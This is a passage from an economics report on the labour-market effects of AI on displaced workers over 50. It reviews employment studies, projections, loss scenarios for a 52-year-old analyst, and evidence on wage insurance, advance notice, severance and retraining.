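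Longer job searches are a serious setback for people who lose their jobs, but they barely affect employment figures. If 3 percent of a group lose their jobs in a year and each needs five more weeks to find another, the group's employment over that year is about 0.3 percent lower. No payroll study of this kind could detect a change that small.

### Did exposed jobs weaken before ChatGPT?

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that most of these studies are wrong to treat ChatGPT's release as the start of AI's effect on jobs. They used monthly state unemployment records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in each broad occupation group was claiming benefits. That risk is normally 20 to 80 percent lower in AI-exposed occupations than in others. The gap began to narrow in early 2022, months before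 ChatGPT's release, and then stabilized even as more people used AI.

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Frank and colleagues found a large effect for the period after ChatGPT when they left out interest rates, but it almost vanished when they allowed rates to affect exposed occupations more than others. The retirement brief also compares the periods before and after ChatGPT's release, so some of the increase in older workers' exits may be due to higher interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Mei's comparison has the same problem if employers in exposed fields were hiring less for those reasons.

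Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap for young workers kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates peaked. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changed neither the 18-point gap nor the 0.9-point figure for workers over 50. However, the adjustment relies on the effects of interest rates before 2020, mainly in goods-producing industries, and may not capture what happened to office work after 2022.

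The young workers' gap itself is also open to doubt. It falls from 18 points to 9 when the economists compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates. For 2022 to 2024, a national survey shows a gap of about 2 points, compared with 13 in ADP's records. If AI caused little of the 19 percent shortfall, the lack of a similar shortfall among older workers is weaker evidence that experience protects people from AI.

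The timing argument also has limits. AI systems were improving before ChatGPT, and employers may have acted on what they expected AI to do, so no single date cleanly separates the periods. The unemployment records combine all ages and end in October 2025, before AI agents came into wide use at work. Dominski and colleagues date that change to January 2026 and find the largest declines in young workers' employment in the first half of 2026.

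### What the null results can rule out

A null result, or a finding of no clear effect, can mean either that there was no effect or that the data were too imprecise to detect one. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) asked how large a loss of employment could be consistent with such results. Their benchmark was the loss that would occur if employers turned every hour that AI saves into lower employment.

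In US surveys between late 2024 and mid-2026, workers reported using generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their hours and saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours, or roughly 0.36 hours for each hour of use. At that rate, an occupation that spends 10 percent of its hours using AI could do the same work with about 3.6 percent fewer people. A study would have to rule out a 3.6 percent fall in employment to show that employers had not cut that many jobs.

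Meng and Chen re-estimated one widely cited comparison of exposed and unexposed occupations and found that the data were compatible with a fall in employment of up to 3.9 percent in an exposed occupation. In a second comparison, the limit was 4.5 percent, above the 3.5 percent fall expected if all the time saved by AI had become lower employment. Neither null result therefore rules out that this has already happened. The calculation assumes that AI hours are proportional to measured exposure and that every occupation responds in the same way, and Meng and Chen chose some details after seeing the results.

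Their benchmark also limits how large any undetected job losses could be. Total employment would be only about 2 percent lower even if employers had turned all the time workers reported saving into job cuts. That figure could be too low if AI now does some work without a worker involved, because a survey of users would miss those hours.

Estimates for older workers alone are also imprecise. Dominski and colleagues' estimate of the change in the number of workers aged 50 to 64 ranges from a fall of about 4.5 percent to a rise of about 3 percent for each standard deviation of extra exposure.

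### Can employers' claims about AI be trusted?

Employers increasingly give AI as the reason for layoffs. Lichtenberg reports that employers cited AI for 120,136 announced job cuts in the first nine months of 2026, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. That was about 21 percent of all announced cuts, more than for any other reason.

An employer's claim that AI caused its job cuts is weak evidence, because blaming AI can make a company look modern when the real causes are poor results or earlier overhiring. Critics call this "AI washing". Employers can also reduce staff because of AI without announcing it, by not replacing people who leave, so a count based on their explanations could be too high or too low.

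Hyman and colleagues came closest to checking such claims. They chose six large employers that had announced AI-driven mass layoffs, carried them out between March 2024 and April 2025, and seemed plausibly to have cut the jobs because of AI. They used legally required layoff notices to find the planned dates. New unemployment claims from these firms had been about 100 a week and jumped in the week of the layoffs. After adjustment for normal turnover, about 58 percent of the affected workers filed within ten weeks, and a disproportionate share came from occupations highly exposed to AI.

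The layoffs were real, and they fell on the kinds of work that AI can do. But a software company that was only cutting costs would also lay off programmers, so the pattern does not show that AI was the reason. Showing that would require data on which firms had adopted AI, and for which tasks, before they cut staff.

Even if every claim were true, the announced AI cuts would be a small part of all job loss. The latest US displacement survey counted 7.4 million people of any tenure who lost jobs from 2023 through 2025, an average of about 1.9 million every nine months. The 120,136 announced cuts equal about 6 percent of that average, though some may never happen and many small cuts are never announced.

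## Could displacement by AI be milder or harsher than past layoffs?

Displacement by AI could be milder or harsher than past layoffs, but for professionals in their fifties it looks more likely to be harsher. After an ordinary mass layoff, people can apply to other firms for the same kind of work, whereas AI could reduce the need for that work at many firms at once. But AI may also make experienced judgment more valuable and new occupations quicker to learn. This comparison relies on evidence from earlier technologies, tests of what AI can do, and economic models.

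### Does experience keep its value?

Automation can raise the value of experience. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the effect depends on which tasks are automated. If software takes over the simple parts of a job, workers spend more time on the difficult parts, fewer people qualify, and pay rises. If it takes over the difficult parts, more people can do the job, so employment grows and pay falls.

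Computers changed two US office jobs in opposite ways between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost simple bookkeeping tasks and kept the problem-solving. Their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, such as computing prices, and were left mainly with counting and stocking. Their typical pay, also adjusted for inflation, fell from $14.30 to $12.43 an hour, while their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million.

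Autor and Thompson compared the task lists of 303 occupations in 1977 and 2018, rating each task by how specialized the vocabulary in its official description was. An increase of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise was associated with 18 percent higher pay. If AI prepares the data and leaves the judgment to people, an experienced analyst should therefore earn more.

That is less reassuring for an analyst who has lost a job. The 18 percent is a rise in an occupation's average pay, and Autor and Thompson could not tell how much of it came from raises and how much from less expert workers leaving. The 2018 average excludes the clerks who left as their occupation shrank by a third. Four occupations also did not fit the pattern, including telephone operators, whose employment collapsed. The theory assumes that every occupation keeps some tasks that machines cannot do.

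Much of what experienced professionals know is tacit, meaning they can use it but could not write it down as rules. Older software needed explicit instructions, so this knowledge was hard to automate. As Autor and Thompson (2026) point out in *Beyond Job Displacement*, AI learns from examples and can pick up rules that nobody has stated. They still expect senior software engineers to gain in the near term, because AI does work that is routine for senior engineers but relies on a junior engineer's main skill.

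The speed of AI progress makes that hope less secure. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best system scored 2.5 percent when the index came out in October 2025. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2.

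A freelance project comes with a written brief and ends with a finished product, so it requires little knowledge of a particular organization. Work inside an organization is harder for AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

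Judgment still has value in late 2026, but a 52-year-old needs that value to last until about 2039. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will have broadly familiar jobs in 2030, and less certain about 2040.

### A projection based on earlier technologies

Kogan and colleagues used their findings on patents to project what AI would do to the earnings of people already in each occupation. In simplified notation, the change in a worker's earnings is

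Δln(*W*) = −*aR* + (*b* − β − ω*h*)*N* + productivity gains

- *R* is the worker's exposure to AI that can do routine tasks, and *a* is the loss it causes.
- *N* is exposure to AI that assists with non-routine tasks, and *b* is the gain from being more productive.
- β is the average loss that existing workers suffer because their skills belong to the old technology.
- *h* is how far the worker's skill exceeds the average, and ω is the extra loss that comes with it. The most skilled therefore lose most.

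Kogan and colleagues had GPT-4 judge which tasks AI could do or assist with, and how easily. For their five-year projection, they assumed that AI would spread equally through every industry and that earnings would respond as they had to earlier technologies. The projection leaves out the productivity gains that all workers share.

| Occupation group | AI does routine tasks | AI assists workers | Existing skills go out of date | Total |
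|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | −0.7% | +4.7% | −5.8% | −1.9% |
| Business and financial | −1.5% | +7.7% | −9.6% | −3.5% |
| Computer and mathematical | −2.0% | +5.8% | −7.3% | −3.5% |
| Legal | −0.8% | +3.3% | −4.1% | −1.6% |
| Office and administrative | −6.9% | +6.8% | −8.6% | −8.7% |
| All occupations | −2.7% | +5.0% | −6.2% | −4.0% |

In business and financial jobs, most of the loss comes from outdated skills. The average existing worker loses 3.5 percent of their salary, while a newcomer with no old skills would gain about 6 percent by the same estimates.

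These losses are averages that include the many people who keep their jobs. The projection also relies on GPT-4's estimates of what AI could do. If AI now completes work that it could once only assist with, some of the gain in the third column would become a loss.

### Do the fallback jobs shrink too?

A displaced analyst who can't find another analyst job will usually look for work that uses similar skills. The model in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2026) shows why AI could close off these jobs as well.

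In the model, an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and each worker is better at some tasks than others. A worker's pay depends on skill at each task, weighted by the time the job gives to it. When AI takes over a task, the worker divides the freed time among the remaining tasks in proportion to their old shares. The resulting change in pay is

time share of the automated task × (average skill at the remaining tasks − skill at the automated task)

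Suppose analysts spend 40 percent of their time processing records, 30 percent on analysis and 30 percent advising clients. AI takes over the records, and the analysts then split their time equally between analysis and advising clients. The table gives two analysts' skills and pay as approximate percentages above or below average.

| | Records | Analysis | Advising | Pay before | Pay after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
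| Analyst strong at records | +30 | +10 | −10 | +12 | 0 |
| Analyst strong with clients | 0 | +10 | +30 | +12 | +20 |

Both workers earned the same before and would have the same occupational exposure score, but one loses about 12 percent and the other gains about 8 percent. In the full model, pay across the whole occupation can also change with costs and demand.

Freund and Mann sorted about 19,000 official task descriptions into 38 groups and estimated workers' skills from the jobs and pay recorded in a survey of Americans that began in 1979. They assumed that AI would take over the share of each group that earlier researchers had rated as fully automatable, and that it would be only just productive enough to be worth using.

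Moderate exposure raised pay on average because workers could concentrate on the tasks they did best, but high exposure lowered it because AI took over those tasks. People who stayed in highly exposed occupations had both the biggest gains and the biggest losses. Those who stayed and lost were "trapped" because their potential pay had also fallen in the two occupations that suited them next best. Analytical skills fell in value and social skills rose, so people with strong analytical skills were more likely to lose pay.

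Moving between occupations can also reduce the harm from displacement. *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?*, a summary from the economics research institute RFBerlin, describes a model in which workers leave the occupations that AI hurts most, which spreads the effect and narrows the differences in pay gains. In the model, the share of workers who are scientific technicians falls by about 2.5 percent, while the shares in mechanical and transport jobs rise by almost 1.5 percent. This result depends on how easily people can change occupations, and a 52-year-old technician is unlikely to retrain as a mechanic without a large loss.

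Freund and Mann's model probably understates the risk for displaced older workers, because everyone in it has a job, nobody ages, and employers never reject applicants. It also overstates some losses because it rules out learning. The finding about related occupations is still a good reason to expect harsher losses, because older professionals have mostly fared best when they could return to similar work.

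### Is change slow enough for retirement to absorb it?

Retirements and other departures can prevent layoffs only if employment falls slowly. Suppose 3 percent of an occupation's 100,000 workers retire or leave for good each year and employers hire nobody. After ten years, the occupation is 26 percent smaller without any layoffs. If employers need the same reduction within three years, departures cover only about 9,000 of the 26,000 job cuts, and about 17,000 people are laid off.

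The number of accounting clerks fell by only about 1 percent a year between 1980 and 2018, so retirements could have accounted for most of the decline. By contrast, factories quickly wiped out handloom weavers' workshops after 1815, and Autor and Thompson note that working-class living standards took five decades to begin to rise.

Economies have often adapted to new technology by training a new generation. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2020), in *Technological Transitions with Skill Heterogeneity Across Generations*, found that in rich countries, recent innovations favoring cognitive work drew many more young people into that work, but not older people. Autor and Thompson likewise argue that new kinds of expertise usually benefit different people from those whose expertise has become obsolete. Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that firms automate too quickly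 when displaced workers need time to change jobs and cannot borrow enough to live on meanwhile, because firms do not bear those workers' losses.

So far, US employers have adjusted to AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners, and employment of workers over 50 has held up. This is mild for people who have jobs but harder on those who have already lost one, since a firm that avoids layoffs by freezing recruitment has no opening for an analyst displaced from another firm. It also cannot continue indefinitely, because once a firm has few junior staff left, further cuts have to come from experienced people.

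### Do AI tools shorten retraining?

AI could make it easier for displaced workers to start again. Autor and Thompson cite a study in which AI tools helped new customer service agents mainly by letting them master the job sooner. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) argue in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* that AI lowers the expertise needed to enter occupations. In Althoff and Reichardt's (2026) model, AI raises average wages and narrows inequality whether progress is slow or rapid, mainly because it simplifies tasks.

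Shorter training matters most to people with few working years left. Suppose a 52-year-old can earn $75,000 a year without retraining, or $90,000 in a new occupation. Two years of full-time training would cost $150,000 in missed pay and add $165,000 in earnings by age 65, which is barely worthwhile even before fees and interest. Six months of training would cost $37,500 in missed pay and add $187,500.

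But easier entry also brings in more competitors, which holds down pay in the new occupation. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe opposing effects on pay, which rises as workers become more productive and falls as their skills become less scarce. In the example, six months of training would still pay off if the $15,000 advantage halved, but not if employers preferred younger applicants with the same new certificate, as the hiring experiments suggest many would.

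A skill that people learn quickly with AI may not stay valuable for long. In chess, teams of humans and computers briefly beat computers playing alone, until the computers improved. Autor and Thompson think the same may be happening in customer service. AI tools probably help people who change jobs by choice more than displaced workers in their fifties, whose main difficulty is getting hired.

### Does a recession come at the same time?

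Davis and von Wachter found that past layoffs cost workers far more when unemployment was high. If AI raises productivity and average wages, as Althoff and Reichardt project, people would spend more and firms in other fields would hire, so displaced workers would be looking for work in a good job market.

AI displacement could itself weaken the job market. If many well-paid people lost their jobs within a year or two, they would cut their spending while competing for the same vacancies. Discrimination against older applicants also tends to rise with unemployment. A displaced analyst could then face recession-like conditions in professional work even if the rest of the economy were growing. The state of the job market is the hardest condition to predict, and it could outweigh the others.

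### Three scenarios for a displaced 52-year-old

Suppose a 52-year-old analyst earning $100,000 loses the job. Pay in that job would have grown by 1 percent a year after inflation, and the analyst had planned to work until 65. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the present value of the lost 13 years of pay is $1,041,000. The scenarios leave out taxes, benefits, severance pay and pensions.

- **Mild.** The analyst's experience keeps its value, and a similar job is available within months. As in Huckfeldt's data on people who stayed in their occupation, earnings recover within about four years.
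- **Like past mass layoffs.** The analyst falls behind by the same amounts as the manager in the earlier example. The chance of never working again brings the average loss between the 17 and 25 percent that Bartal and colleagues' model gives for ages 45 and 55.
- **Harsher.** Related occupations shrink together during a recession. The yearly gaps follow the earlier recession example, plus $5,000 from the second year because people displaced by technology have lost more than other displaced workers. The chance of never working again is a little above the 20-point employment gap that Chan and Stevens found four years after a job loss at 55.

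| | Mild | Like past mass layoffs | Harsher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in year 1 | $20,000 | $25,000 | $39,000 |
| Yearly gap in years 2 to 5 | $15,000, falling to zero | $18,000 | $30,000 |
| Yearly gap from year 6 | none | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Chance that the layoff ends the career | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 4 |
| Loss if the analyst works again | $48,000 (5%) | $142,000 (14%) | $252,000 (24%) |
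| Average loss, including those who never do | $97,000 (9%) | $232,000 (22%) | $449,000 (43%) |

The chance of never working again accounts for about half of the average loss in every scenario. In the middle column, raising only that chance from 1 in 10 to 1 in 4 would increase the average loss to about $367,000, and switching only to the harsher yearly gaps would increase it to about $331,000.

If AI also cut the pay of analysts who keep their jobs by 3.5 percent throughout, the old job would have been worth about $36,000 less, so the measured cost of displacement would be smaller by up to that amount.

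For someone displaced in late 2026, the middle scenario seems the best starting point. The mild scenario requires a quick return to similar work, but people displaced from AI-exposed jobs have recently taken about a month longer than others to find any job. The harsher one requires related occupations to shrink together, which employment figures for workers over 50 do not yet show. However, the middle scenario includes no extra risk of losing the next job to AI, as could happen to an analyst who finds work in 2027 and is displaced again in 2031, at 57.

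## Do wage insurance, notice and cash support reduce the losses?

Wage insurance and advance notice have both reduced older workers' losses. Wage insurance raised earnings for at least four years, and longer notice helped for about two. Severance pay and longer unemployment benefits protect living standards but do little to raise later pay. The best evidence, all of which predates generative AI, comes from age limits in an American program for workers displaced by foreign trade and in Swedish agreements for white-collar staff.

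### How US wage insurance worked

The United States piloted wage insurance in 2002 and made it permanent in 2009. It was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for people who lost jobs because of imports or because production moved abroad. The program mainly offered retraining and up to three years of unemployment benefits. People aged 50 or over could take wage insurance instead.

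The payment was half the difference between old and new pay:

yearly payment = ½ × (old pay − new pay)

The wage insurance lasted up to two years and paid at most $10,000 in total. Only people whose new job paid $50,000 or less qualified. The two years began when the worker found a job or ran out of ordinary unemployment benefits, whichever came first, so a search that outlasted those benefits used up some of the time.

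| Old pay | New pay | Half the yearly gap | Paid over two years | Share of the two-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $40,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | 50% |
| $100,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 | $10,000 | 10% |
| $100,000 | $75,000 | $12,500 | nothing | none |

The $50,000 limit excluded many professionals, so the scheme suited clerical workers better. An analyst whose pay fell from $100,000 to $75,000 would have received nothing, and one who took a $50,000 job would have reached the $10,000 maximum in about five months.

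Over 30,000 people received payments between 2009 and 2021, averaging about $5,600 each. Wage insurance ended in 2022 along with the trade program.

### Workers on either side of age 50

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used the program's minimum age of 50 to estimate its effects. People who lose their jobs at 49 and 51 are much alike, but only the older ones could claim wage insurance straight away, so a sudden jump in employment or earnings at age 50 is probably an effect of the program. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The study linked the program's files to US earnings records for 76,500 workers, most of whom lost their jobs in mass layoffs after the 2008 recession.

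Age 50 also matters for another reason. US disability benefits become easier to get at that age, and some people then stop working. Hyman and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for people whose employers' layoffs the Labor Department had refused to attribute to trade. These workers could not get wage insurance at any age. The estimated effect is

(jump at age 50 in approved layoffs) − (jump at age 50 in rejected layoffs)

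Two years after the job loss, crossing age 50 raised earnings by 7.0 percent of earlier pay in the approved layoffs and lowered them by 7.1 percent in the rejected ones. The estimated effect of wage insurance is the difference, about 14 points. Half of that estimate depends on the assumption that easier access to disability benefits at 50 would have reduced earnings equally in both groups. A check at age 55 supports the assumption. Disability rules loosen again at that age while wage insurance stays the same, and employment in the approved group fell by about as much as it had in the rejected group at 50.

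Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, but this advantage disappeared by the end of the fourth year. Total earnings over the four years were $18,260 (27 percent) higher, not counting the insurance payments. About two-thirds of the gain came from more time in work. The rest came from higher earnings among people with jobs, mainly in the fourth year, and the three economists could not trace this part to better employers.

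Wage insurance makes a lower-paid job more attractive. Someone who used to earn $50,000 and takes a $40,000 job receives $45,000 a year in total while the payments last, so they have reason to search harder and accept an offer sooner. Workers' starting pay was no lower, even though this incentive could have pushed them into worse jobs. Pay offers tend to fall as unemployment lengthens, so returning to work about three months earlier probably made up for being less choosy.

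But the scheme did not bring people back to work who would otherwise have stayed out. About 80 percent of ineligible workers just under 50 found a job within four years, and the share among eligible workers was almost the same. This limits the scheme's value for older professionals, because the chance of never working again accounted for about half of the 52-year-old analyst's average loss in each scenario.

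Even for an analyst who works again, wage insurance would cover only a small part of the long-run loss. In the middle scenario, pay falls short by $25,000 in the first year and $18,000 in the second. Without any limits, wage insurance would pay half of that shortfall, $21,500, which is about 15 percent of the $142,000 long-run loss. Covering much more of the loss would require payments that last longer.

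The study is also weak evidence about professionals and people near 60. The workers in approved layoffs had earned about $45,000 a year, and only 17 percent had a college degree. The method measures the effect at age 50, when people have more years left to benefit from a new job than they do near 60. The main estimate covers employers where many people were likely to use the scheme, and other ways of choosing the employers gave earnings gains between $12,000 and $22,000. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia records, suggested that wage insurance and the program's retraining may have similar long-run effects.

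### Did it pay for itself?

Hyman and colleagues estimate that wage insurance more than paid for itself. It cost the government about $3,100 per eligible worker, including administration, but raised tax revenue and reduced unemployment benefit payments by a total of about $10,800 over four years.

A broader scheme would probably save less. Slightly over half of the $10,800 saving came from lower unemployment benefits, which the trade program paid for far longer than the 26 weeks usual in most states. Still, the extra taxes alone would have covered the cost. A larger problem is that fewer than 0.3 percent of new unemployment claimants were eligible. If millions of workers had wage insurance, some would take jobs that other applicants would otherwise have filled, so the total gain to the economy would be smaller than the sum of the insured workers' gains.

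Similar schemes elsewhere had less effect. Canada tested payments of 75 percent of the gap between old and new pay in five cities, but workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and few qualified. Germany paid people aged 50 or over 50 percent of the gap in the first year and 30 percent in the second, but they had to apply before starting the new job, and few did. The American pilot also had a 26-week deadline, and few people used the scheme until Congress removed that deadline. Over 30 percent of the eligible workers who found jobs under the later rules took longer than 26 weeks, so the deadline would have excluded many of the people who had the most trouble finding work.

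### Longer notice in Sweden

The best evidence on notice comes from Swedish white-collar workers aged about 55. The law there requires one to six months' notice of a layoff, depending on tenure, and many white-collar agreements add six months for people over 55 with ten years' service. *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency* (Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2024) uses data from 2005 to 2016 to compare private-sector workers who learned of their layoff just before turning 55 with those who learned just after.

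| | Just under 55 | Just over 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Average notice | 6.7 months | 9.3 months |
| Earnings in the following calendar year | 361,000 kronor | 399,000 kronor |
| Pay cut in the first new job | 9.3% | 6.1% |

Average notice rose by less than six months because the rule did not cover everyone and employers could offer severance pay instead. Workers just over 55 received extra severance worth about half a month's pay.

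Longer notice kept people in their old job for another 1.3 months but did not change how soon they started a new one, so they spent almost 1.3 fewer months out of work. Over two years, the whole package was worth about 1.6 months' pay, or roughly $13,000 to someone earning $100,000. Less time out of work accounted for 59 percent of this, severance for 27 percent and higher pay in the new job for 14 percent.

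Longer notice reduced the initial loss, but the benefit did not last. Two years after the announcement, annual earnings in the two groups were about the same, and both were still roughly 26 percent below their earlier level.

Notice seems to help because people search more effectively while they still have a job. Cederlöf and colleagues estimate that the same amount of searching is about 12 to 25 percent more likely to lead to a new job for employed people than for unemployed people. Someone still earning a wage can also hold out for better pay.

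After workers got notice, their productivity fell by roughly a third, and some firms kept people on longer than they needed them. The gains from better and quicker job moves still exceeded these costs to employers by about 30 percent of a month's pay per worker. This estimate is for giving more notice to workers who already have nearly seven months, so it can't be used to work out how much two months would help someone who would otherwise get none.

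### Written notice in the United States

American workers usually get much less notice. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988 requires large employers to warn workers 60 days before a layoff, and New York and New Jersey require 90 days.

In the latest US displacement survey, about 45 percent of long-tenured workers received written notice. The share was 58 percent among those whose workplace closed or moved, 42 percent among those whose employer abolished their position, and 32 percent among those who lost their jobs because there was too little work. Within each of these groups, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found no statistically significant difference in re-employment between workers with and without notice.

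Comparing how many workers find jobs with and without notice can't show whether notice helps, because the two groups may face different job markets. Suppose notice raises the chance of finding work by 5 percentage points, but mostly goes to people leaving large employers, who compete with their former colleagues for the same jobs. If 62 percent of them would have found work without notice, 67 percent do so with it. If 67 percent of people leaving smaller employers find work without notice, the two rates are the same and the comparison shows no benefit.

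The survey also records whether people had a job in January 2026, up to three years after they lost their old one. In Sweden, the effect on employment faded within 12 months, so a similar survey would have missed most of it. The survey also doesn't reliably count people who moved straight into a good job. The Swedish study avoids these problems by comparing people just under and just over 55, who had similar jobs and previous pay and differed mainly in how much notice they got.

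### Severance pay and longer unemployment benefits

A month of severance and a month of notice give a worker about the same money, but they affect the job search differently. Cederlöf and colleagues separated the two effects using the fact that younger workers received more severance when they lost their jobs alongside many coworkers over 55. An extra month of notice cut time out of work by 0.6 months over two years and raised pay in the first new job by 1.7 percent. Severance of about a month's salary lengthened time out of work by 1.5 months and did not raise pay.

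Card, Chetty and Weber (2007) found a similar pattern in Austria. Severance worth two months' earnings lengthened time out of work by only about ten days and did not noticeably raise later wages. The Swedish effect may be larger because workers there could negotiate for severance, and those who accepted it may have had the least to gain from searching while employed.

Longer unemployment benefits have had small and conflicting effects on pay. Manning and Aguirre report that Nekoei and Weber found 0.5 percent higher wages in Austria after a nine-week extension, while Schmieder and co-authors found lower wages in Germany. The Austrian gain would be worth $425 a year on an $85,000 salary. Benefits let people wait for a better offer, but offers also get worse the longer people wait, and either effect can be larger.

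Cash support can still succeed, because its main purpose is to let people pay their bills. The economist Raj Chetty has also argued that a longer search can be good for people who would otherwise have to take the first offer. Cash may also help some of them find secure work. Manning and Aguirre cite a 2024 study by Figueiredo and colleagues in which displacement reduced the chance of having a permanent job by 19 percent within a year and 12 percent after five years. The fall was significantly smaller for workers who received a lump sum, and the benefit was twice as large for those with little money to fall back on.

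### When income support becomes early retirement

Benefits paid only to people out of work can lead older workers to stop looking for a job. Among workers in the rejected American layoffs, the share employed two years later was 7.7 percentage points lower just above age 50, when disability benefits become easier to get. Wage insurance instead gives people a reason to find work, because only those with a job can receive it.

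Long unemployment benefits can also support people until they can claim a pension. Austria's rules in the 1980s probably did this, though Ichino and colleagues did not test longer benefits directly. In Germany today, someone who loses a job at 61 can draw unemployment benefits for up to two years and then claim a pension at 63.

The standard 26 weeks of unemployment benefits in the United States is too short to support a 55-year-old until retirement. But for a 61-year-old with little chance of another job, benefits that last until a pension starts may be the most useful help available. They protect the person's income, even though an earnings study would still show a loss.

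### Proposals for workers displaced by AI

No US federal program pays income support specifically to people displaced by AI. They can claim ordinary state unemployment insurance and may get two months' notice from a large employer. Several proposals would add more support.

The most concrete proposal is the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which Senator Ron Wyden and other Democrats introduced on October 23, 2026. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that it would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits and extend them to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent. A "jobseeker's allowance" would support people the ordinary system does not cover, such as gig workers. A program called Transition Wages would pay people displaced by technology for up to 26 more weeks while they retrained. The bill was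 unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Senate, and it will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Transition Wages supports people before they return to work, unlike wage insurance, which adds to lower pay afterward. On past evidence, its payments would help people meet their living costs but would raise their later earnings only if the retraining worked.

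Other proposals do include wage insurance. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* calls for a federal wage insurance program. *Resilient by Design*, by the economist Ioana Marinescu, proposes an "AI Adjustment Insurance" that would combine wage insurance with longer unemployment benefits and retraining. It also favors a guaranteed income if AI causes lasting mass joblessness. Litan, who has argued for wage insurance since the 1980s, presents a plan with cost estimates in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) instead proposes that labor unions run unemployment benefits and retraining.

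Solon and Gramm oppose such programs in *Government Won't Help AI Job Transition*, arguing that earlier efforts did little for the people they were meant to help and raised costs for everyone else. The evidence on how severance and longer benefits affect later pay partly supports them. Wage insurance is a clear exception, since it raised earnings and cost the government nothing overall.

A scheme only for people displaced by AI would also need a way to identify them. In the trade program, investigators had to judge whether imports or something else, such as automation, had caused each layoff. They approved about 61 percent of applications, and the outcome depended partly on which investigator handled the case. AI's role is harder to establish because employers' explanations for job cuts are unreliable. Of two analysts who lost similar jobs in the same month, one could qualify only because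 the employer's announcement mentioned AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* calls for stronger support for people who lose a job "for any reason", which would avoid this problem. Such a scheme would cost more, but older workers would not have to prove that AI caused their job loss.

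## Do retraining, job-search help and hiring rules reduce the losses?

Retraining and job-search help can raise displaced workers' earnings, but usually by much less than a layoff reduces them. The same training course is worth less to a 55-year-old than to a 35-year-old, who has more years to use it. Subsidies for hiring older people have mostly paid for hires that employers would have made anyway, and stronger age-discrimination laws may help older applicants a little. This evidence all predates generative AI, and very little of it concerns professionals over 50.

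### College courses in Washington State

The most detailed evidence on retraining older people comes from *Should We Teach Old Dogs New Tricks?* (2003) by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, who also measured the Pennsylvania losses. They linked the earnings of over 65,000 people who lost jobs in Washington State in the early 1990s to the records of 25 community colleges, which are two-year public colleges with low fees. Everyone in the sample had held the lost job for at least three years and stayed attached to the state's workforce throughout the 14 years of data, so the study leaves out people who never worked again. About 15 percent completed at least one course. More than half of these students were 35 or over, and those 35 or over were 43 on average.

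One academic year of courses raised long-term earnings by about 8 percent for the older men and 10 percent for the older women, about the same as for younger students. The gains showed no sign of fading. For an analyst who earned $100,000 and now earns $75,000, an 8 percent raise would be $6,000 a year, or about a quarter of the $25,000 loss.

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan report in a companion article, *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, that a year of quantitative courses raised older men's earnings by about 10 percent, and older women's by more. A year of less quantitative courses raised their earnings by only 3 to 5 percent. Yet about half of the credits that displaced men earned, and nearly two-thirds of those that women earned, were in the less quantitative courses.

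Students chose to enroll, so they may have differed from other displaced workers in ways the records don't show. The economists tested for this by checking whether courses appeared to affect earnings before students had taken them. They found some signs of such differences, but they think their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high.

The cost of studying is harder to estimate than the benefit. Older people who studied roughly full time earned 75 percent less while they were enrolled than similar people who didn't study. Some of them may have enrolled because they couldn't find work, in which case studying cost them less than this. For older men, the return to society was 10.8 percent a year if studying cost them no earnings and 3.9 percent if it cost them the full 75 percent. When the economists counted half of the lost earnings as a cost of studying, each dollar spent on older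 men produced $1.34 in benefits to society, compared with $2.04 for younger men.

### Why fewer working years shrink the return

A course pays off only while the person keeps working. In simplified notation, the net gain is

*d* × (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ᴺ) / *r* − *C*

where *d* is the yearly raise that the course brings, *r* is the interest rate, *N* is the number of working years left and *C* is the cost, including missed pay. Jacobson and colleagues give an example in which a course costs $10,000, raises earnings by $2,000 a year, and the interest rate is 2 percent. They calculate the gain at ages 30 and 50. The table adds two older people, and everyone retires at 65.

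| Age | Working years left | Present value of the raise | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| 50 | 15 | $25,700 | $15,700 |
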